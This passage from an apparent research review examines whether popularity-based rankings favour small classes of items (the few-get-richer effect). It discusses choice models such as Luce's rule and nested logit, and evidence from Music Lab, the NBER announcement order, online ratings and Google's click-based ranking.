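With 3, 8 or 12 dog pictures in the list, the dogs got about five points more than their popularity alone would have given them, and with 17 they got twelve points less. The evidence for the effect therefore comes mostly from the list with 17. The effect was also weaker than the model predicted, with a gap of 18 points between 3 and 17 dog pictures instead of the simulated 30.

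The share did not fall steadily as the number of dog pictures rose, because it was higher with eight than with three. Germano and colleagues attribute this to chance. They asked about cats and dogs after assigning people to groups, so they couldn't balance the groups, and the list with eight dog pictures happened to get more dog people. When they simulated 100 people per list with the same mix everywhere, the share fell from 75% with three dog pictures to 67%, 60% and 47%. Their explanation is plausible because the expected shares without rank also differ by five points between the two groups. But the simulation uses the model that the experiment was meant to test, so it isn't additional evidence for the effect. The uneven groups don't undermine the main comparison, because the groups with 3 and 17 dog pictures had the same proportion of dog people.

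Dogs were the more popular animal in every list, and Germano and colleagues ran no lists in which the cats started at the bottom. The experiment therefore can't show whether a small class that few people like would gain in the same way. That case matters for their warning that the effect may help a few "fake news" items reach the top.

The pet experiment also made people unusually likely to choose a category before choosing an item. The researchers asked the question about cats and dogs beforehand to activate people's preferences. People saw a photo only after clicking its button, so they had little reason to prefer one cat button to another except its place in the list. News readers can compare headlines, and a good headline from the other side may tempt them.

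### Choosing the class first or clicking by rank alone

The size of the effect depends on whether indifferent users choose the class first, as in the 2019 equation, or click by rank alone. Suppose a list has 20 items, with 3 of one class at the top and 17 of the other below. Suppose also that 40% of users are fully committed to each class and the remaining 20% are indifferent. The table shows the share of all clicks that the top three items get under each assumption about the indifferent users.

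| Rank factor β | Indifferent users choose the class first | Indifferent users click by rank alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 54% | 46% |
| 1.22 | 57% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 54% |

If indifferent users click by rank alone, the effect disappears at β = 1.22, because the top three places get only 46% of their clicks. The effect returns when that share passes 50%, at a β of about 1.26. A class with a single item would need a β of about 2.

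β seems to be lower than that for news. It was 1.09 in the 2025 experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues. In their 2026 follow-up, among people who could see likes and shares, the top article got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%, a ratio of about 1.1 for each of the nine steps between them. With β that low, a few-get-richer effect in a list like the one above would depend entirely on people choosing the class first.

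The difference is larger when nobody is committed to either class. If everyone chooses the class first, the three items rise to the top and get 83% of the clicks at β = 1.22. If everyone clicks by rank alone, all 20 items are equivalent, so each averages 5% of the clicks over many reruns and the three together get 15%. The proof in the 2019 paper covers populations with few committed users, where the effect comes entirely from choosing the class first.

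The earlier model by Germano and Sobbrio depends on the same assumption, the division by class size. They call the advantage of the fewer "an almost mechanical property of popularity-based rankings" and list five variations in which it survives, but all five keep the division. Without it, a site's pull on a searcher is its score times its worth, so only the combined score of the false sites matters. As long as the false sites are a minority, that score settles at the same level however many sites share it. In the example with 21 websites, a lone false site gets 39% of clicks with the division and eventually none without it.

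The cat-and-dog experiment gives some support to the idea that people choose the class first. If a class's size mattered only because it determines how many places the class fills, then with β = 1.22, three pictures in the top three places should get fewer clicks than the seventeen below them, whatever mix of tastes people have, because the top three places have less than half of the total pull. The three pictures got more clicks. But rank alone could also have produced this result if the top three places had more than half of the pull. They may well have, since participants could see only three or four buttons without scrolling, and the estimate of 1.22 comes from a model in which people choose the class first.

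### The duplicates problem

Germano and Sobbrio had a good reason for dividing by class size. The standard formula for choices that involve some randomness comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Each option $s$ has a value $v_s$, and the chance of choosing it from a set $A$ is

$$P(s) = \frac{v_s}{\sum_{t \in A} v_t}$$

According to this rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer, a property that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule predicts badly when two options are nearly the same. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) gives the usual example. A traveller takes the car 50% of the time, a red bus 25% and a blue bus 25%. The two buses leave at the same moment and are equally good. If the blue bus stops running, Luce's rule predicts that the traveller will take the car two thirds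 of the time and the red bus one third. A real traveller would presumably take the red bus whenever they would have taken the blue one.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960 with an example about recordings, quoted in *Deviations of rational choice*. Someone choosing between a Debussy quartet and either of two recordings of a Beethoven symphony picks Debussy with probability 3/5. If all three recordings are on offer, Luce's rule lowers that probability to 3/7. Under the rule, then, adding a second recording of the same symphony would make a person who usually picks Debussy choose Beethoven more often than not.

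Economists call this the duplicates problem. Under Luce's rule, adding a left-leaning article to a news list takes clicks from all the other articles, in proportion to each one's popularity. If readers choose the class first, the new article takes clicks only from other left-leaning articles. The problem also affects AI systems that choose among options with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities, because it has the same independence property. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) proposes a replacement that detects similar options and discounts them.

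Germano and Sobbrio cite a solution from Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*. In their "attribute rule", a person first picks an attribute and then picks an option that has it, using Luce's formula both times. If the only attributes are "cat" and "dog" and a person values them equally, the chance of choosing a particular cat picture is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{M_0}$$

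where $M_0$ is the number of cat pictures. This is exactly the propensity that the 2019 model gives an indifferent user.

Gul and colleagues warn that whether options count as duplicates depends on who is choosing and can't be determined from the options alone. A red bus and a blue bus are different to someone who cares about colour. Similarly, a researcher can sort articles into left and right, but some readers may sort them by outlet or by how interesting the headline is, and others may not sort them at all.

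*LESS is More* (2020) extends the attribute rule from categories to continuous features, so that items can be similar by degrees. This may describe political leaning better than two separate categories would.

### Between the two extremes

Economists often use the nested logit model when some options are similar. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) calls it the most commonly applied generalisation of Luce's model. It sorts the options into groups, or nests. *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) explains that the model can be read as a person first choosing a nest and then a product within it. A parameter sets how closely the options in a nest substitute for one another, so the size of a nest can matter fully, partly or not at all.

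A similar parameter shows how far people must go toward choosing the class first for the few-get-richer effect to appear. Suppose that, before rank comes in, a class's total pull on an indifferent user is proportional to

$$M_k^{\sigma}$$

where $M_k$ is the number of items in the class. With σ = 0 the user chooses the class first, and with σ = 1 every item counts separately. In the list with 3 items on top, 17 below and 40% of users committed to each class, the three get more than half of the clicks at β = 1.22 whenever σ is below about 0.9. With σ = 0.5 they get 53%. So if position matters this much, even a slight tendency to treat items of the same class as duplicates produces a small effect.

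At β = 1.09, the effect appears only if σ is below about 0.45, so people must be more than halfway to choosing the class first. The effect is also small, since even at σ = 0 the three items get only 54% of the clicks.

### Do people choose a category first?

Luce's rule often fails, and similar options compete with each other more than with different ones. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* describes experiments from the 1970s in which the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that adding an option similar to an existing one changed the odds between the existing options. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that independence often fails in real data too. *Analyzing Website Choice Using Clickstream Data* tested independence on households' choices of which website to visit and rejected it.

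These findings rule out σ = 1 in many situations, but they don't show that σ is 0, which the 2019 equation assumes. They also don't show how people choose. Tversky's explanation, elimination by aspects, is that people consider one feature at a time and drop every option that falls short on it. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* illustrates this with three cars, two of which are alike. A buyer who considers fuel efficiency drops the two similar cars and picks the third, while a buyer who considers price drops the third and picks one of the similar two.

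Readers would choose in much the way that Germano and colleagues assume if they first asked "left or right?", but not if they first asked "is this about something I care about?" *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* offers a rival explanation in which people overlook small differences between options and never choose a category.

Research on partition dependence gives more direct support to the idea that categories matter. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* reviews evidence that people choose differently when the same options are grouped differently, because they spread their choices over the groups as well as the individual options. Studies have found this effect in charitable donations, wine and food choices, and prediction market prices. In one study, students decided how to spread free lunches over an academic year that could be divided in different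 ways.

Clicking on a ranked list differs from this in two ways. Someone dividing lunches or donations can give something to each group, but a person who clicks once can choose only one item. These studies also rely on grouping the options, while a popularity ranking mixes left-leaning and right-leaning articles in order of clicks.

Some evidence suggests that a smaller category does not gain. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that when people selected news results on Google, rank and "representativeness", the share of results on the page from the same source, mattered more than how familiar they were with the source. If readers chose a source first and then one of its articles, the number of its articles should not affect its total clicks. This finding is only loosely related to the few-get-richer effect, because a news outlet is not a political class, and Google may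 show more results from a source when that source suits the search better.

Extra items can help a class. In the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto discovered, adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose one of the existing options. A weak left-leaning article could in principle draw readers to a better one beside it, which would give a larger class an advantage. Neither Luce's rule nor a model in which people choose the class first allows for this.

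### Work since 2019

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with classes of unequal size. The three researchers who ran the original later worked with D'Ignazi and others on the 2025 news experiment, but it included two articles for each political stance, so it could not test the effect.

*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021) wrongly presents its simulations as confirming the 2019 result of Germano and colleagues. The 2021 paper simulated systems that recommend people to follow and found that fewer and fewer accounts ended up with most of the exposure. This kind of concentration is the rich-get-richer effect, and it occurred among members of the larger group as well as the smaller one.

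### An experiment that would settle it

In the simplest test, researchers would drop the popularity ranking, show each person 20 real headlines in random order, with 3, 10 or 17 of them from left-leaning sources, and record one click. The random order would keep position bias from favouring either side on average. If three of the headlines are left-leaning, readers with no political preference should give them a little under half of their clicks if they choose a side first and then a headline, and 15% if they treat every headline separately. A few hundred such readers would be enough to tell these cases apart and to estimate σ if their behaviour falls between the two. The researchers could also hide the left and right labels from half of the readers, to see whether people group the articles only when a site does it for them.

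Germano and colleagues published data that allow a rough version of this test. Of the participants who saw the fixed-order list with three cat pictures above seventeen dog pictures, 13 said they were neither cat people nor dog people. With β = 1.22, about two of them should have clicked a dog if they chose the class first, and about seven if they clicked by rank alone. This sample is too small to settle the question, but a result near either number would be informative.

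Testing the effect itself requires several lists for each class size, each re-sorting as people click. Three is too few, because even if all three lists with a small class beat all three with a large one, a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares only the order of the results, gives a p-value of exactly 0.05. D'Ignazi and colleagues had three lists per condition, which was not enough data for significance when they counted each list as one observation.

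Ten lists with 3 left-leaning articles and ten with 17, each with 250 readers, would need 5,000 clicks. D'Ignazi and colleagues collected about 6,000 from 1,534 people by giving each person four topics, so a test on this scale is feasible. Researchers should ask about political leaning before assigning people to lists, to balance the groups, and should start the small class at the top in half of the lists and at the bottom in the rest. They should also repeat the test with a class that only a minority of readers prefer.

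For news, the predicted effect is small. With β = 1.09 and 40% of readers committed to each side, a class should get 54% of the clicks when it has 3 articles and 46% when it has 17. Detecting this eight-point difference would take about 600 clicks per class size if clicks were independent, and more because they are not. If indifferent readers of the shuffled lists gave three headlines only 15% of their clicks, the model would predict no few-get-richer effect at this β, and the larger experiment would be worth running only for lists where position matters much more.

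## How well does popularity measure quality?

Popularity is a noisy measure of quality if the same item would end up with a different popularity in a rerun. It is biased if it predictably overstates the quality of some items, such as those that started near the top. It is uninformative if knowing an item's popularity doesn't help predict its quality. A noisy and biased measure can still be useful, just as someone can tell a child from an adult using a wobbly bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high. To test these claims separately, a study needs a measure of quality that popularity hasn't influenced, and preferably several reruns with the same items.

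### The same songs in parallel worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used Music Lab, a website that offered free songs by unknown bands, to run the same market many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Each person saw a menu of 48 songs and could play any of them, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. A student radio DJ and a music editor had checked the list beforehand and recognised none of the bands.

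One participant in five joined an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, in random order. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. The measure of a song's quality is its share of the downloads in the independent group. This share reflects what these people like when nobody influences them, but also partly how catchy the song's title is, since people chose what to play by name.

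In the first experiment, each person saw the songs in a grid in a different random order, so popular songs did not get better positions. In the second, the site listed the songs in one column in order of downloads. The table combines results from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) with averages over the eight worlds from the reanalysis by van de Rijt. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and runs from 0, when all songs get the same share, to 1, when one song gets everything.

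| | Grid in random order | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, the eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Chance that a person played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a person played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Rank correlation with quality, first half of downloads | 0.63 | 0.57 |
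| Rank correlation with quality, second half of downloads | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| The same for a sample of independent downloads, second half | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Popularity was a noisy measure of quality. Salganik and colleagues measured the noise as the average difference between a song's shares in two worlds. In both experiments this difference was larger than the one between two random halves of the independent group. It was about 50% larger in the sorted list than in the grid, although Salganik and Watts put the probability of such an increase arising by chance at about 6%. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the ranking.

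In the second half of the grid experiment, downloads in the worlds matched quality about as well as an equally large sample of independent downloads did. The independent sample has a small advantage because its downloads also went into the measure of quality. The match was worse in the sorted list, where the correlation in one of the eight worlds was only 0.46. These correlations cover only the new downloads in each half. A chart of total downloads also includes the early ones, so it improves more slowly.

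Van de Rijt suggests that popularity matched quality poorly at first because early visitors could not try all 48 songs and had no guidance on which to play, so many missed the best ones and downloaded mediocre songs. Later visitors mostly played popular songs, which tended to be better than average, and downloaded the ones they liked. On this account, the chart improved because people still decided for themselves after listening.

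The difference between the two columns of the table is not purely an effect of sorting, because the layout also changed and the audience went from 36% female in the first experiment to 74% female in the second. But later experiments by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg, which varied position and popularity counts separately, found that the order of a list can create as much inequality and unpredictability as Music Lab did, even when people see no counts.

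### The size of a lead

Popularity gave a much worse idea of how far apart songs were than of their order. Salganik and Watts imagined an executive who has to predict each song's share of downloads in one of the sorted-list worlds. Their error measure adds up the differences over all songs:

$$e = \sum_{s=1}^{48} |m_s - \hat{m}_s|$$

Here $m_s$ is the song's actual share and $\hat{m}_s$ is its predicted share. If the executive predicts 1/48 for every song, the error is 0.77. Knowing each song's share in the independent group reduces the executive's error by only 16%, to 0.65.

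Much of the remaining error concerns the size of the songs' shares rather than their order, so this doesn't show that quality had little to do with success. For any set of shares, the total deviation from an equal split is at most twice the Gini coefficient, which for the independent group is 0.38. Replacing equal shares with the independent group's shares can't reduce the error by more than that, so the executive could have removed at most about half of it even if every song had kept its exact rank. The sorted list turned modest differences in appeal into large differences in downloads, and no survey of independent listeners could have predicted how large.

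A third experiment used the same songs and a sorted list with 2,930 people, who were older and more international than the earlier teenage participants. Their independent choices correlated only weakly with the teenagers' (0.37). "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds, but fifth and sixth in the two new worlds. Success in one audience was almost useless for predicting shares in the other, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other. A chart is therefore evidence of what its own audience likes, but much weaker evidence of what a different audience would like.

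### A chart turned upside down

Salganik and Watts tested the effect of a false chart in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), which had more than 12,000 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the ranking in two worlds, giving the most popular song the download count and place of the least popular one, swapping the second with the 47th, and so on. From then on, the counts rose only with real downloads.

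For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. Songs that the inversion promoted did better than they otherwise would have, and songs that it demoted did worse, though the very best songs eventually recovered. The inversion also weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. A bad chart therefore hurts visitors as well as particular bands, because visitors who start with poor songs find less that they want.

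Van de Rijt looked at the same data in pairs. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the inversion put the worse song ahead. In all 20, the better song then got a larger share of the pair's new downloads than its displayed popularity would suggest, so the false lead shrank. In most pairs, the better song got more downloads than its rival after the swap. The most extreme swap was between the first and last songs, which put the former leader at the bottom of a page that people had to scroll through. In the second half of the period after the swap, the former leader still got 75 downloads to its rival's 74 in one world, and 99 to 58 in the other.

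Van de Rijt compares each song with its false starting position and finds recovery, while Salganik and Watts compare it with what would have happened without the swap and find lasting damage. Both findings can be true, but the experiment ended too early to settle their disagreement about what would have happened next. The best evidence for full recovery is still van de Rijt's own experiment, which didn't use a ranked list.

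### Science stories ordered by popularity or by quality

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested whether a different ranking rule would make success follow quality more closely. They recruited 1,621 people through Google ads and showed each of them ten science stories in a column. Each person opened one story, read it and chose whether to recommend it. They measured a story's quality by its conversion rate, the fraction of its readers who recommended it.

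The experiment had 16 worlds of about 100 people, four for each of four rules. In some worlds, bars showed how many recommendations each story had received.

| Order of the stories | Popularity bars | Top story's share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of recommendations | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By conversion rate | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By conversion rate | No | 27% | 0.45 |
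| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When stories were ranked by popularity, a different one came first in each of the four worlds, and Abeliuk and colleagues describe two of these winners as low in quality. When stories were ranked by conversion rate and people saw the popularity bars, one of the same two stories came first in each world, and those two were similar in quality. The researchers conclude that showing people what others like doesn't by itself make success unpredictable, and that the ranking rule matters.

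The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Abeliuk and colleagues calculated conversion rates from all 16 worlds combined, so at any moment the worlds that ranked by quality all displayed the same order. Those worlds would have tended to produce the same winner even if that order had been wrong. Four popularity worlds each had their own order. The researchers acknowledge that a real site has only one world from which to estimate quality.

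The stories may also have been almost equally good. Their conversion rates ranged from about 35% to about 50%, with each rate based on about 160 readers on average. If all ten stories had been equally good, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 12 points between the highest and lowest rates. In the random-order worlds, the top story got 19% of the recommendations. If ten identical stories shared about 40 recommendations, the top story would get about 18% by chance. When items are this similar, a popularity ranking that picks a different winner each time is noisy, but readers lose little by it.

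The experiment suggests that position distorts popularity mainly by changing which stories people open. A story in first place got about 30% of clicks when the order was random, and about 40% in the worlds with bars. Yet the researchers found no sign that a story's place or the ranking rule changed the chance that someone who had opened it would recommend it. With so few readers per story and place, they could have missed a small effect. Still, the result matches the one for hotels on Expedia.

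### Citations and the order of an announcement

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom rerun history, but an arbitrary order can sometimes partly substitute for doing so. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that publishes economists' working papers, emails more than 23,000 subscribers a list of that week's new papers, about 20 on average. Until 2015 the order depended on when staff finished processing each paper. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that this order was almost unrelated to the papers' observable merits, such as whether an author had written a highly cited paper before.

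The paper at the top of the list got an estimated 39% more views, 34% more downloads and 31% more citations than others announced in the same week. (The researchers reported 33%, 29% and 27%, which they read directly off a logarithmic scale.) Second place brought no statistically reliable gain. Views and downloads fell gradually down the list and rose a little for the last paper, but citations did not fall with rank below first place.

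A high place in an email can thus give a paper an advantage that lasts for years and raises the citation counts that universities use to judge economists. Citations rise roughly in proportion to views, so the additional readers seem to cite the paper at about the same rate as everyone else. This again suggests that a high place affects what people find more than what they think of it.

The citation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 69%. A bias that is large for one paper can also be small for the whole ranking, because only one paper in 20 comes first and citations vary widely for other reasons. A rough calculation from the published standard error suggests that first place explains about 0.2% of the variation in citations (on the logarithmic scale). First place could easily decide which of two similar papers looks better, but it could not make an ignored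 paper famous. After these findings, the NBER began to shuffle the list separately for each email, so that no paper gets the best place with every subscriber.

The NBER announcement promotes a paper once, whereas a popularity ranking keeps updating. A popularity ranking would have put the first paper on top again the following week, with 33% more views. The NBER result therefore shows the effect of a single accident of order, before any feedback from the ranking.

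### Who does the rating

Many sites ask people for ratings so that they don't have to rely on clicks, but average ratings are biased too. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Online Ratings* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2018) showed that, in more than 80 million online ratings, items with high averages tended to attract more new ratings than items with low averages. An average that starts too low by chance is therefore less likely to be corrected than one that starts too high.

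Suppose many identical restaurants each deserve three stars, and the first customer at each gives either five stars or one, with equal chances. Later customers go to the five-star restaurants, and their ratings bring those averages down to three. Nobody goes to the one-star restaurants, so their ratings stay at one. The average over all restaurants is then two stars, although every one deserves three. The errors are mostly underestimates, and they are largest for items with few ratings. Le Mens and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment and in large sets of online ratings.

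Position bias makes click counts overstate the quality of lucky items. Average ratings eventually correct for good luck, but they leave unlucky items rated too low. A site that sorts by average rating would combine the two biases, and it would also keep showing people the items it already has the most data on.

For news, the political diversity of a site's audience may indicate quality better than the audience's size. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political Audience Diversity and News Reliability in Algorithmic Ranking*, combined the browsing records of 6,890 Americans with experts' ratings of news sites' reliability, which don't depend on traffic. Audience size was a weak guide to reliability. Sites whose visitors had more varied political views tended to have higher journalistic standards than sites with extreme, uniform audiences.

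The researchers then added audience diversity to a standard recommendation algorithm. The algorithm suggested more trustworthy sites, especially to people who had been visiting the least reliable ones, and its suggestions remained relevant. A plausible reason is that agreement is weaker evidence of quality when people share a motive for it. Visitors who all like a site's politics may have come for the politics, but left-leaning and right-leaning visitors to the same site probably share some other reason. Reliability was rated by site, so the result doesn't show whether diversity identifies the better of two articles on the same site.

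Popularity is least informative about quality for news. In Music Lab, popularity and quality both depended on what people enjoyed, so each download was relevant evidence. Readers can't easily check whether a news site is accurate, and many may not visit it for accuracy. More clicks would only give a more precise measure of what readers enjoy, not of whether the site is accurate.

### Which differences in quality survive

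The two-item model predicts that a list with a rank factor of 1.22 can hide differences in appeal of less than 22%, but not larger ones. Music Lab is consistent with this but can't test it precisely. In the sorted-list experiment, the independent group downloaded each song about 46 times on average (2,192 downloads in total). The difference between two such songs has a standard error of roughly 20% of their average count, so the counts are too imprecise a measure of quality to show which of two songs is better when they differ by 20%.

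Most of the songs also appear to have been fairly similar. In the independent group of that experiment, the Gini coefficient of 0.19 means that two randomly chosen songs differed on average by 38% of the mean song's share. Sampling noise alone would produce a difference of about 24%, which leaves a typical real difference of around 30%. Many pairs of songs were close enough for early luck to matter, so it isn't surprising that middling songs could end up almost anywhere. The songs at the two ends differed by much more and rarely changed places for long.

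The number of items people inspect before choosing may matter as much as the size of the quality gap between items. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) models users who inspect $K$ items and always choose the best, however small the difference. Popularity affects only which items they inspect. The chance of drawing an item at popularity rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, as in the model of Nematzadeh and colleagues.

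Even these perfect judges can preserve a wrong order. Suppose there are ten items, $\alpha = 1$, and each user inspects two. The second-best item is ranked first and the best is ranked second. The best item wins whenever someone inspects it, which happens 35% of the time. The second-best wins when someone inspects it but not the best, which happens 43% of the time, so it stays ahead. If users picked their two items at random instead, the best item would win 20% of the time and the second-best 18%, and the order would correct itself.

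In the general model, Gaeta and colleagues find that the correct order always emerges at $\alpha = 0$ if people inspect two items. When $\alpha$ is above 0 but no more than 1, people may need to inspect very many. When $\alpha$ is above 1, inspecting a few is enough, but the best item then takes most of the market. Mistakes affect the best items first, and adding users who always take the most popular item makes everything worse. The finding for strong popularity bias ($\alpha > 1$) is more optimistic than that of Nematzadeh and colleagues, in whose simulations a steep ranking often settled on a bad order, mainly because Gaeta's users never pick the wrong item when several good ones are near the top.

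The third Music Lab experiment offers some evidence that popularity reflects quality better when people try more items. Participants who could see the counts played about seven songs each, twice as many as the teenagers with the same sorted list. Success varied less between worlds, and knowing the songs' independent shares reduced the prediction error by 38% instead of 16%. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. But independent shares also differed more in this group (a Gini coefficient of 0.27 instead of 0.19), so larger differences in appeal could explain part of the improvement. There were also only two worlds to compare.

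None of these experiments divided items into classes that different people prefer, so they provide no evidence on the bias that the few-get-richer effect would add. In theory, that bias could be much larger than the others. Suppose that, in the model of Germano and colleagues with β = 1.22 and only indifferent users, three equally good items of one class rank above seventeen of the other, and the best of the seventeen ranks fourth. Users choose a class first, so the fourth item competes with the other sixteen for its class's clicks, and it would have to be about 11 times as attractive as they are to move up a place. If users treated every item separately, it would only have to be 22% more attractive than the item above it.

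## Do real platforms rank the way the models assume?

The models assume that everybody sees the same list and that only clicks determine its order. Neither assumption holds on large platforms. The best evidence about any of these platforms comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. Google's engineers testified, and many internal documents became public.

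### Clicks in Google's ranking

Google ranks pages partly by clicks. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) described a system called Navboost, which records the pages people clicked after each search. The former Google engineer Eric Lehman called it "just a big table", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*. For each search, the table holds the number of clicks each page received. The court also quoted an internal Google document: "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." In an internal talk, Google told staff to discuss the use of clicks only with people who needed to know.

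Google doesn't rank pages by clicks alone, according to notes on two calls between Google engineers and an expert in the case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and its *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Google uses more than 100 basic signals, and three of them are fundamental: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and clicks. The click signal takes account of how long people stayed on the page before going back to the results, so a page that people leave at once should gain less than it would from a plain count of clicks. Google also scores each page's quality, and this score is mostly the same whatever the search.

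Google's engineers also ran into position bias. An early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. For a search such as "currency conversion", the signal would have kept a reasonable first link on top even if it was no better than the second. An engineer then developed a version that corrects for position. The explanation of how it works is blacked out in the published notes, so outsiders can't tell how much bias remains. Google was resisting an order to share its data at the time, which gave it a reason to stress its own engineering.

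Two features of the system weaken the effect of early luck. The first is that Google combines the logarithms of its basic signals. In the earlier two-item example, with β = 1.22 and one item 15% more attractive than the other, the worse item gets only 6% more clicks when it is on top, but that is enough to keep it there if the list is ordered by clicks alone. If clicks enter as a logarithm alongside other signals, a 6% lead adds little to the score, and a slight advantage in page quality could cancel it.

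The second is that Navboost uses only the last 13 months of clicks, whereas the proof that a popularity ranking settles assumes that clicks never expire. In the same example, the worse item leads by about 3 clicks in every 100 when it is on top, and the better item by about 17. Over 100 clicks, the lead typically varies by about 10 by chance. If a search produces only 100 clicks in 13 months, the wrong order soon reverses, while the right one usually lasts. If it produces 100,000, the worse item's lead is about 3,000 with a chance variation of about 300, so a lead it gained by early luck can last indefinitely. Expiring old clicks therefore helps mainly with less common searches.

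Newer parts of Google's ranking rely less on clicks. Some older systems learned from up to a trillion examples of user behaviour, while newer ones need about a billion and can generalise to searches for which Google has little click data. In 2024 the court found that these newer systems supplemented Navboost but did not replace it.

In September 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors, including which links people click and how long they hover over them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Both sides appealed, and the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) in October. Because the order in which Google shows links affects which ones people click,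 a rival that learned from these clicks without correcting for position would copy some of Google's ranking along with people's preferences.

### One list or several

Navboost counts clicks separately by location and device type, so its click table doesn't produce a single worldwide ranking. Social media platforms go further and order posts differently for each user.

In the model of Germano and colleagues, separate lists weaken the few-get-richer effect. Suppose 40% of readers prefer left-leaning news, 40% prefer right-leaning news, and both groups pick their preferred side 90% of the time. The other 20% are indifferent. If only three of 20 sources lean left, they rise to the top of a shared list, where right-leaning readers also see them first. If right-leaning readers have their own list, the three sources fall to the bottom of it. The table shows the left-leaning sources' long-run share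 of all clicks, assuming readers choose a side before they choose a source.

| | One shared list | Separate lists for left-leaning, right-leaning and indifferent readers |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1.22, 3 left-leaning sources | 70% | 56% |
| β = 1.22, 17 left-leaning sources | 30% | 44% |
| β = 1.09, 3 left-leaning sources | 60% | 53% |
| β = 1.09, 17 left-leaning sources | 40% | 47% |

The few-get-richer effect doesn't disappear, because the small class still tops the list that indifferent readers see. Separate lists make no difference if partisans never click the other side's items.

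### Likes and shares

Many platforms give extra credit when a like or share follows a click. The engagement weight η is the size of this credit, so a click alone counts as 1 and a click followed by a like or share counts as 1 + η. This favours items that readers often like or share after clicking, even if those items get no more clicks than others.

Suppose two articles are equally attractive and one stands directly above the other. Half of the lower article's readers like or share it, compared with 35% of the upper one's. The lower article overtakes if

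$$\frac{1 + 0.5\,\eta}{1 + 0.35\,\eta} > \beta$$

With β = 1.09, this happens when η is above 0.76, so a like or share needs to count for only about three quarters of a click.

These figures are close to those that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured in 2025. They showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political stances, in an order drawn at random for each person. Each person clicked one article, read it, and said whether they would like or share it on social media. The clicks gave the β of 1.09. About 50% of strongly left-leaning and 47% of strongly right-leaning people said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of the others. (People whom a researcher asks straight after reading probably say yes more often than they would press a real button.)

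The researchers then had 1,534 people use 24 lists that re-sorted as people clicked, with about 253 visits to each. Half of the lists ranked articles by clicks alone and showed everybody the same order. The other half gave left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning people separate rankings and set η at 100. At that weight, about 100 likes and shares count for 10,000 and the 253 clicks for 253, so likes and shares almost entirely determine the order. The table shows each kind of article's average position in each ranking, where 1 is the top.

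| Article's stance | Clicks alone, shared | Likes and shares, left-leaning people | Likes and shares, centrist people | Likes and shares, right-leaning people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Moderately left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Moderately right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Strongly right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

Ranking by clicks alone put centrist news on top, although participants' own opinions clustered towards the two ends of the scale. This is probably because centrist articles can draw clicks from both sides. In the personalised lists that ranked articles higher for likes and shares, left-leaning and right-leaning people clicked about 20% more often on extreme news from their own side, and 15% to 20% less often on centrist news.

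The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the researchers' simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on both extremism and polarisation. The significance tests also treated each click as a separate observation, although there were only three lists for each topic and condition.

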